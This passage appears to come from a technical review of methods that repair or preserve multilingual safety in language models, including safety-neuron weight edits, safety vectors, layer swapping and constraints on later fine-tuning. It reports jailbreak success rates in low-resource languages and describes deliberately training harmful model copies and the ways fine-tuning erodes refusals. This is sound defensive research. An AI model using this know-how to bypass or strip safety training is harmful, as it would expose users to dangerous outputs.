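Sparse weight editing tries to make a harmful request in a language such as Bengali produce the same safety-neuron activations as its English version. It changes only the weights $W$ that feed the safety neurons in the feed-forward part of a layer. The change $\Delta W$ is the one that minimizes

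$$\lVert X_h\,\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_s\,\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2, \qquad D = Y - X_h W$$

Each row of $X_h$ is the layer's input for one harmful Bengali request, and the matching row of $Y$ contains the English activations. $D$ is therefore the gap that the edit should close. The rows of $X_s$ are inputs from harmless requests, and the squared double bars mean the sum of all squared entries. The first term is small if the edit closes the gap. The second penalizes any change on harmless requests, and the third keeps the weight changes small so that the edit doesn't fit chance features of a few examples. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of these two penalties. Liang and colleagues also limit the rank of $\Delta W$, as in LoRA.

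Without the rank limit, this is a regularized least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$M = Q^{-1}X_h^{\top}D, \qquad Q = X_h^{\top}X_h + \gamma X_s^{\top}X_s + \lambda I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. To apply the rank limit, the program keeps the parts of $M$ that matter most to the objective, which aren't always the parts with the largest numbers. It splits $Q$ into $R^{\top}R$ and multiplies $M$ by $R$, so that changes of equal size affect the objective equally. It then uses a singular value decomposition to break $RM$ into separate directions ordered by strength, keeps the strongest $r$, and multiplies the result by $R^{-1}$ to return to the original scale. By a standard theorem, no other change of rank $r$ gives a lower value of the objective.

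An invented layer with two inputs and two safety neurons, A and B, shows the calculation. Two harmful requests about theft have the input (2, 0), and neuron A needs to rise by 4.5 to match English. A harmful request about fraud has the input (0, 1), and neuron B needs to rise by 4. A harmless question about banking also has the input (0, 1), so this layer can't distinguish it from the request about fraud. Let $\gamma$ be 2 and $\lambda$ be 1. Then

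$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \quad RM = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

With a rank limit of 1, the program keeps the 6 and drops the 2. It then divides the 6 by 3 to get 2, the change to a single weight, which connects the first input to neuron A.

| Request | Rise needed | Rise without rank limit | Rise at rank 1 |
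|---|---|---|---|
| Theft (harmful) | 4.5 in A | 4 in A | 4 in A |
| Fraud (harmful) | 4 in B | 1 in B | 0 |
| Banking (harmless) | 0 | 1 in B | 0 |

The edit nearly closes the gap for theft. For fraud, it can't close the gap without changing the response to the banking question by the same amount. Without the rank limit, the edit closes part of the fraud gap and changes the banking response somewhat, and at rank 1 it changes neither response. An edit of this kind can work only if the layer's inputs already differ between harmful and harmless requests in the target language. The results of Aziz and colleagues are encouraging evidence that they do.

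### Results in eight languages

Liang and colleagues tested small models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families. They translated 313 harmful English requests into Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew, and used a guard model to label the answers. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over all eight languages except in the last column. For comparison, it includes reward-gap matching, the training method by Zhao and colleagues.

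| Model | Before | After edit | After reward-gap matching | After both | Bengali, before and after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 57.2 → 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 35.1 → 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 58.1 → 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 50.2 → 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 31.3 → 19.2 |

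The edit reduced average attack success by 38–65%. It did better than reward-gap matching on the Llama models and worse on the Qwen models. Bengali remained by far the least safe language after the edit, even though the method is meant for languages like it. In Hebrew, the edit slightly increased unsafe answers from both Llama models, from 109 to 115 for the smaller model and from 39 to 46 for the larger.

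The models mostly kept their general ability. The largest losses were in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose score on MGSM (multilingual mathematics) fell from 27.5 to 25.1, and Qwen2.5-3B, whose MMMLU score fell from 47.2 to 44.9. All the other changes in these five models were smaller than a point. Llama-3.2-1B started only slightly above chance on MMMLU, so its score there had little room to fall.

Liang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. The harmless examples in their objective came from a collection of reasoning questions, so the second term may not keep the model from refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

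In an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, Liang and colleagues tested what the edit needs to work. They compared two ingredients, "UtilityAnchor" and "Regular", but did not define either label.

| Ingredients | Attack success | MGSM | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.27 | 18.58 | 26.54 |
| Both | 17.53 | 18.36 | 27.22 |
| UtilityAnchor only | 68.57 | 0.11 | 24.21 |
| Regular only | 17.25 | 11.02 | 26.02 |

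The paper describes the two components as two kinds of example (anchor samples) and concludes that the edit needs a balance of both. It says that "Regular" alone gives weaker safety gains, but attacks succeed slightly less often with "Regular" alone than with both. The numbers would make more sense if "UtilityAnchor" meant the term for harmless inputs and "Regular" the term that keeps weights small. Under that reading, removing the size limit could let the weight changes grow large enough to wreck the model, while removing the harmless examples would leave the model just as safe but cause it to lose much of its mathematical ability.

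Other choices mattered less. Attack success stayed between 14.9% and 17.5% for every rank from 4 to 512. Picking the neurons with another group's method gave an attack success of 14.9%, lower than with the researchers' own method. The researchers didn't test random neurons, which had worked surprisingly well in the training experiments, so it is unclear how much the choice of neurons contributes.

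### Safety vectors

Researchers were already repairing safety with arithmetic on weights in 2024. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, wanted to restore refusals that a model had lost while learning something else, such as following instructions in Hindi. Their method, RESTA, needs a safe model with weights $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ and a harmful copy of it, $\theta_{\text{harm}}$. They made the copy by fine-tuning Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The difference between the two is the safety vector, and they added half of it to the weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ of the model they wanted to repair:

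$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{ft}} + 0.5\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{harm}})$$

Subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's would have been simpler, but those two models differ in helpfulness as well as safety. The harmful copy should stay helpful, so the difference between it and the chat model should mostly concern safety.

Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired models that they had fine-tuned on Chinese, Hindi or English instructions, code or mathematics. On three outside tests in English, unsafe answers fell on average from 18.6% to 5.1% for models trained with LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned models. The vector used for the repair came from English questions and worked less well in Chinese. On the group's own test, unsafe answers from two of the LoRA models fell from 34.6% to 14.3% on the English questions, and from 55.1% to 37.8% on the Chinese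 translations.

A safety vector also depends on the harmful data used to make it. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes rebuilding RESTA with different harmful data because the original set was unavailable. Liang and colleagues add that deliberately making a harmful model is risky.

### Changing only some attention heads

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, also use a harmful copy but change only about 3% of the weights. These weights belong to selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer:

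$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\, m \odot (\theta_{\text{harm}} - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit, and $m$ is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the rest. If every entry of $m$ were 1, this would be RESTA applied to the safe model itself.

To choose the heads, Lemofouet and colleagues translate five simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, into each language. They give the model example questions with shuffled answers, which makes the right answer less likely. Then they replace one head's output with its average output on correct examples. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head counts as important for that language. This search finds heads that help with ordinary tasks, but it doesn't test the researchers' claim that these heads are responsible for harmful outputs.

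Banerjee and colleagues also made a single edit for twelve languages, using heads that were important in at least three quarters of those languages. On MultiJail, average attack success against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 42% to 19% in five high-resource languages and from 39% to 23% in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. In Bengali alone, it fell only from 34% to 32%. Against Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, it fell from 20% to 4% in the high-resource languages and from 22% to 19% in the other three. On the group's own test, the edit made Phi-3.5 less safe in five languages, including Thai, where attack success rose from 5% to 16%.

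Soteria changed MMLU scores by at most 0.1 points. The researchers didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests. They write that initial attack success rates in low-resource languages often exceeded 60%, but the highest initial rate in their table is 52%.

### Swapping layers between models

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, combine two fine-tuned copies of the same assistant. One copy, the language expert, is fine-tuned on 70,000–80,000 instructions in a language such as Korean, and the other, the safety expert, on 2,000 English safety examples. For each layer, they measure how much each copy's weights changed, relative to the size of the original weights and to the changes in that copy's other layers. The combined model takes each layer from the copy in which it changed more, or averages the two if the difference is small.

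The method chooses which layers to transplant using only the weights, although Lemofouet and colleagues write that activations determine the choice. For Llama and Korean, safety training mainly changed the middle layers, while language training changed the lowest and highest ones. The pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on MultiJail. The averages cover Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

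| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama, Korean | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 32.6 | 36.1 | 22.2 | 27.2 |
| Language expert | 37.8 | 54.8 | 32.3 | 27.9 |
| Safety expert | 16.0 | 12.4 | 21.6 | 31.4 |
| One copy trained on both sets | 26.0 | 35.9 | 25.8 | 29.2 |
| Swapped layers | 18.7 | 11.8 | 21.5 | 29.9 |

Swapping removed the harm that language training had done, and it worked better on average than training one copy on both sets of data. But in Llama, the safety expert alone was safer still. Swapping is useful only if the language expert has learned something worth keeping, and Llama's had learned little. Llama's language experts scored below the original assistant in mathematics (48.8 compared with 51.5) and on MMMLU (35.3 compared with 37.3), so a developer with these models would have done better to use the safety expert alone.

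Swapping didn't help Qwen3 in Swahili. The guard model that produced these figures rated 27.2% of the original model's Swahili answers unsafe, but it agreed with human labels on only 70% of a small Swahili sample. A second judge, which agreed with the labels on 64%, rated 72.9% of the answers unsafe and also found no improvement from swapping.

### What "training-free" leaves out

Sparse weight editing runs the examples through the model without backpropagation, which takes about a third of the computation of full fine-tuning and no memory for gradients or optimizer averages. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, solving the equations takes roughly $10^{11}$ operations, which even an inefficient program would finish in seconds.

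The method still requires data in the target language. Liang and colleagues need harmful and harmless requests in every language, along with the English versions. They don't need written answers, and they use machine translation for the requests. But Ning and colleagues found that machine translation into Bengali can be unreliable, and if an error makes a harmful request harmless, the edit pushes the model towards refusing it anyway. The same translation system also produced the test, in the same eight languages, so the results don't show how well the edit works on text by native speakers or in other languages.

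Some researchers try to avoid needing data in the target language by adding an English refusal direction while the model answers. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, used 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts. In Igala, a Nigerian language, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 75 points, and it refused only 6% of harmless ones. Llama-3-8B, however, refused every harmless request in Igala. In the smaller models, most of the apparent refusals only expressed uncertainty about the language. In Arabic, adding the direction made Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B refuse fewer harmful requests. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports that a small weight edit, which also used only English prompts, made several models refuse more harmful requests in Arabic, though it worked less well in one of them, Yi-6B-Chat.

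A few examples in the target language may be enough to make such methods more reliable. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it. On average, their models refused harmful requests 54.5 percentage points more often than harmless ones, compared with 33.6 points for the better of two other methods. In Qwen and Gemma, examples from high-resource languages alone worked even better. A lack of data in the target language may therefore be a small obstacle for models that already recognize harm in that language.

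All the methods need an existing source of safe behavior, which weakens them more as a solution to the cost of full fine-tuning than as a solution to data scarcity. Liang and colleagues use the model's own behavior in English, which its developer has already paid to train. This adds no cost if the model is a released assistant, but the edit can't make an unsafe model safe without safe behavior to draw on. Qwen2-0.5B gave unsafe answers to 72% of the English requests, and the edit reduced its average attack success only from 61% to 48%. Ivanova likewise found that how well a refusal direction transfers between languages depends on how safe the model already is in the source language.

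RESTA and Soteria require training a harmful copy, and layer swapping requires training two experts, one of them on tens of thousands of instructions per language. The arithmetic afterwards takes little compute, but the developer may still need enough memory for full fine-tuning. Someone else can sometimes do this training. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) presents a program that repairs unsafe LoRA adapters and calls it "data-free at deployment", because the publisher needs safety data to train it once on pairs of safe and unsafe adapters, but users need none.

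Finally, sparse weight editing treats a nonlinear part of the model as linear. The calculation assumes that raising a neuron's input by 2 raises its activation by 2. In the Llama and Qwen models, the output of one of the two edited matrices passes through a curved function, SiLU. Raising the value there from 2 to 4 raises the result by 2.17, but raising it from −4 to −2 lowers the result by 0.17. An edit calculated to close the gap exactly can therefore fail to close it in the model, or even move the activation the wrong way. This doesn't by itself increase the need for data, but it can reduce the cost savings if the edit falls short and the developer has to train the model anyway. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, the safest models had received both the edit and reward-gap matching, which needs gradient training and translated answers.

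## How well small safety updates survive later fine-tuning

A small safety update saves less work if developers have to repeat it whenever someone trains the model further. People routinely fine-tune released assistants for another language, a company's documents or a subject such as medicine. Even training on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so each fine-tuned model may need its own safety update.

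Repeating the safety training wouldn't take much computing for a small model. By the earlier estimates for 4,000 safety examples and the HarmBench part of MSafeTemp, 44 language versions of a model with 8 billion weights would need 3 GPU-hours of training and 32 of testing. Of this computing, durable safety would save only the training, since the developer would still have to test whether the refusals had survived. It would save more in data and staff time, because a Yoruba version that has stopped refusing may need scarce Yoruba safety data, and the developer may have to search again for a workable data mixture.

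### Harmless training in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (ICML, 2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues measured how harmless training affects refusals. They had a language model write 1,000 ordinary requests with answers, checked that none related to safety, and translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then used LoRA to train six small assistants, two each from the Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, on one language at a time. They tested the assistants on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, both in English and in the training language.

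Compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some settings, including for Gemma-3-4B on Portuguese requests after one pass through the Portuguese data. In English, this model generally complied less often after training in another language, so a developer who tested it only in English could have concluded that it had become safer.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the smallest model in each family complied with, before and after training.

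| Model | Training language | Requests in English | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | – |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | – |
| | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | – |
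| | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

The change in compliance depends on both the training language and the test language. English data raised Llama's compliance in English by only 4 points, while the same data in Portuguese or Hindi raised it by 15 or 16. Training on the Hindi data made Llama comply more often in English but less often in Hindi.

After training, Qwen complied with fewer harmless requests as well as fewer harmful ones, so it probably became worse at answering in general rather than safer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for considering safety and capability together, which would help catch such cases. But capability scores can't replace a safety test, because changes in MMLU scores had no consistent relationship with changes in compliance across the six models.

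Hawkins and colleagues chose a strong training setting to bring out the risks. When they reduced LoRA's scaling factor, $\alpha/r$, from 8 to 2, English training raised Gemma's compliance in English to 44.1%, compared with 65.5% at the stronger setting. They also used the gentler setting to train three models with 8 to 14 billion weights on English and Hindi. Llama-3.1-8B then complied more often in English, while the two Qwen models generally complied less often. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that ordinary LoRA training on harmless data raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-weight Llama assistant from 82% to 95%.

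In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the training language rose more for languages with more digital text. Poor data may partly explain why low-resource languages did not do the most damage, because native speakers judged 17% of the Irish training examples they checked to be inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

### The risk of keeping safety in a few places

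If a model's safety depends on a few neurons or directions, later training might easily undo it. Attack success rose sharply when researchers switched off small sets of safety neurons, so training that accidentally weakened the same neurons could have a similar effect. A safety update spread over the whole model might still work after later training weakened it slightly in many places.

Fine-tuning on harmless data may change safety neurons very little. The gradient for the weights that carry a feed-forward neuron's output is proportional to the neuron's activation, so it is close to zero if the neuron barely activates on harmless text. This protection is incomplete, because with Adam even a weight with a tiny gradient can take a step of normal size. Training can also change earlier layers so that harmful requests no longer activate the neuron. And if the new data resembles safety data, the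 neuron will activate on it. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) notes that safety erodes faster when the two kinds of data overlap.

How far fine-tuning shifts a model's internal representations is a poor guide to how much safety the model loses. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far training moved the direction in the hidden state that separates harmful from harmless requests. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, but the English-trained models often stayed closest to their original compliance rates. In both Llama models, the smallest movements came with the largest increases in compliance.

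The main argument for small updates is that a developer who knows which part of a model controls safety can protect, check and repair that part. *NeST* tested repair by selecting safety neurons in ten assistants, then retraining only the same neurons in ten models that other developers had derived from them for purposes such as Korean, medicine and mathematics. Before this retraining, attack success averaged 44.5% for the originals and 53.8% for the derived models. Afterward, it averaged 0.8% for the derived models. The main *NeST* runs trained about 400,000 parameters per model but used 20,000 examples, half of them harmless, so the method saves far more memory than data.

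The repair works, but this may not be because the location is known. The researchers didn't try to repair the derived models with an ordinary adapter or random neurons, both of which had made models much safer in other experiments. They also didn't test whether a NeST update survives later training, because the original models hadn't received one before other developers trained them. It is also unclear how well defined the location is. Two NeST searches with different random starts selected sets of neurons that overlapped by 77% on average, but the refusal circuits from repeated searches by Yu and colleagues overlapped much less.

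### Which kind of update lasts longest

Nobody seems to have directly compared how well full, low-rank and neuron-level safety training survive later fine-tuning. A fair test would train three copies of one model to be equally safe, one with each method, and then fine-tune all three on the same harmless data. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's LoRA study explicitly excludes later training on other tasks. The repeated LoRA patches by Mou and colleagues held up over three rounds, but the later rounds were also safety training.

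The closest work on neurons is *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SN-Tune and RSN-Tune. RSN-Tune aims to preserve safety when someone later trains the model on another task, by separating the safety neurons from the "foundation neurons" that the model needs for general ability.

The evidence is mixed on whether later training damages safety less when it uses LoRA. *SPQR* (2025) reports that, in image generators, LoRA training on harmless data generally weakened safety less than fuller training did, and that higher LoRA ranks weakened it more. In the RESTA experiments on language models, however, models trained on a new task with LoRA gave about twice as many unsafe answers as fully fine-tuned ones.

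### Limiting what later training can change

Someone with access to a model's weights can also remove its safety training on purpose, but preventing accidental loss is an easier problem. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, try to prevent it by restricting what an adapter can respond to. Their method, GuardSpace, first runs harmful requests through the safe model and collects a layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$. It then finds the directions that none of these inputs use, called the null space, and builds a matrix $P$ that removes everything else from an input. During later training, the layer's weights are $W' + BAP$, and only $A$ and $B$ can change. Since $PX = 0$,

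$$(W' + BAP)X = W'X$$

The layer's output for these harmful requests stays the same whatever the adapter learns. The next layer then receives the same input, so the whole model should answer these requests as it did before.

For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and harmful requests use only the first. $P$ sets the first input to zero before it reaches the adapter. Suppose also that the adapter has learned to add three times the first input and twice the second to the output. It then adds nothing for a harmful request with the input (5, 0, 0), but adds 8 for a mathematics question with the input (1, 4, 0).

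In practice, the protection is probably only approximate, because the program has to treat the least-used input directions as unused. A few hundred requests contain thousands of tokens, which will usually use all 4,096 input directions in a typical layer of Llama 2 at least slightly.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems and then measured the percentage of harmful answers. The table shows their results with harmless training data. AsFT, a competing method, penalizes weight changes that depart from the direction of the original alignment training.

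| Later training | Harmful answers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 8.8 | 24.6 |
| AsFT | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 26.0 |

GuardSpace kept the model almost as safe as before, but AsFT did just as well. GuardSpace's higher mathematics score may come from its larger adapter (rank 128, compared with 8 for ordinary LoRA). Most of the paper's other tests include harmful examples in the training data, and in those tests GuardSpace has a much clearer lead in safety.

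Results for a related method, SaLoRA, are inconsistent. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that the method kept the rate of harmful answers close to its original level after training on harmless data, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that it raised the Llama assistant's refusal rate to 99%. But Zhang and colleagues left SaLoRA out of their comparison because it did worse than every other method in their setup.

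*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* gives a reason to expect such methods to interfere with learning. The researchers trained models on mathematics and then kept only part of the resulting weight change. The part along the strongest directions of the original alignment training improved mathematics more than parts of the same size along random directions, so blocking those directions would also block useful learning. Harmful and helpful prompts also produced overlapping hidden states. GuardSpace's mathematics score shows no sign of this interference, though a harder task might reveal it.

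GuardSpace needs harmful requests but not answers to them. By default it uses 520 requests to calculate $P$ and another 520 to choose starting values for the adapter, but 200–300 were enough for $P$. By standard estimates, the calculations for Llama 2 7B take very roughly $10^{15}$ operations, a few percent of the computation for ten passes over 1,000 short examples. Memory could be a bigger problem, because storing a full $P$ for every layer input would take about 11 GB at 16 bits, nearly as much as the model itself. The calculations depend only on the original model and the harmful requests, so a developer could reuse the results for all 44 language versions. But the researchers worked in English, so it is unclear whether a $P$ calculated from English requests would protect refusals in Yoruba.

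### Choosing which safety examples to add

Developers can also leave the weights unrestricted and mix safety examples into the new data, as Bianchi and colleagues did. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which examples help most. They sorted 2,483 safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. When they added only 50 examples, refusals of harmful requests worked best. One of their most effective methods, behavior-aware sampling, selects these refusals evenly across categories of harm.

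Llama 2 7B was trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with safety examples. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, which was about 58% without any safety examples.

| Safety examples added | 50 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50.7 | 27.4 | 14.4 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Behavior-aware sampling | 46.9 | 20.4 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

Careful selection helps most when there are few examples, but it saves only a modest number, since about 200 random examples would work as well as 150 selected ones. Saving 50 examples can matter if native speakers have to write them. In English they cost almost nothing, since Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write refusals for about 3,000 harmful requests for roughly $0.70. Adding 150 examples lengthens training by only 0.75%, though the collection must also be classified. According to the paper's abstract,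 adding 0.05% more data reduced harm by 41%, but this appears to be the result for 100 examples, which is 0.5%. Larger additions also made the model refuse more harmless questions.

The main experiment is weak evidence about preserving safety, because it seems to have started from the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training to lose. The researchers also tested released assistants, including Llama 3. With 100 added safety examples, its average harm score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.70 when the examples were chosen by behavior-aware sampling, compared with 0.83 when they were chosen at random. All of these tests used safety examples, so they don't show how much of the assistants' original safety the added examples preserved.

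### Repair by deleting weights

Another approach is to finish fine-tuning and then remove the weights that seem to cause harmful answers. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) runs harmful requests with harmful answers through the fine-tuned model. It scores each weight by its size multiplied by the size of its input, and sets a chosen share of the highest-scoring weights to zero. It used 2,000 examples, though 1,000 worked about as well. The repair took two to three minutes on an H100 and added about 2% to the total training time.

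Antidote is designed for training data that contains harmful examples, and it didn't help after harmless training. When Llama 2 was trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, it gave harmful answers to 52.3% of the test requests without Antidote and 52.9% with it. Antidote also lowered accuracy on the task from 95.9% to 93.6%.

The researchers had made the model safer with a LoRA adapter and 5,000 safety examples. In this case, the low-rank safety update seems to have survived later harmless training, so there may have been nothing to repair. But the model had little safety to lose, because in another experiment, a copy that later training had barely changed still gave harmful answers to 52.8% of the harmful requests.
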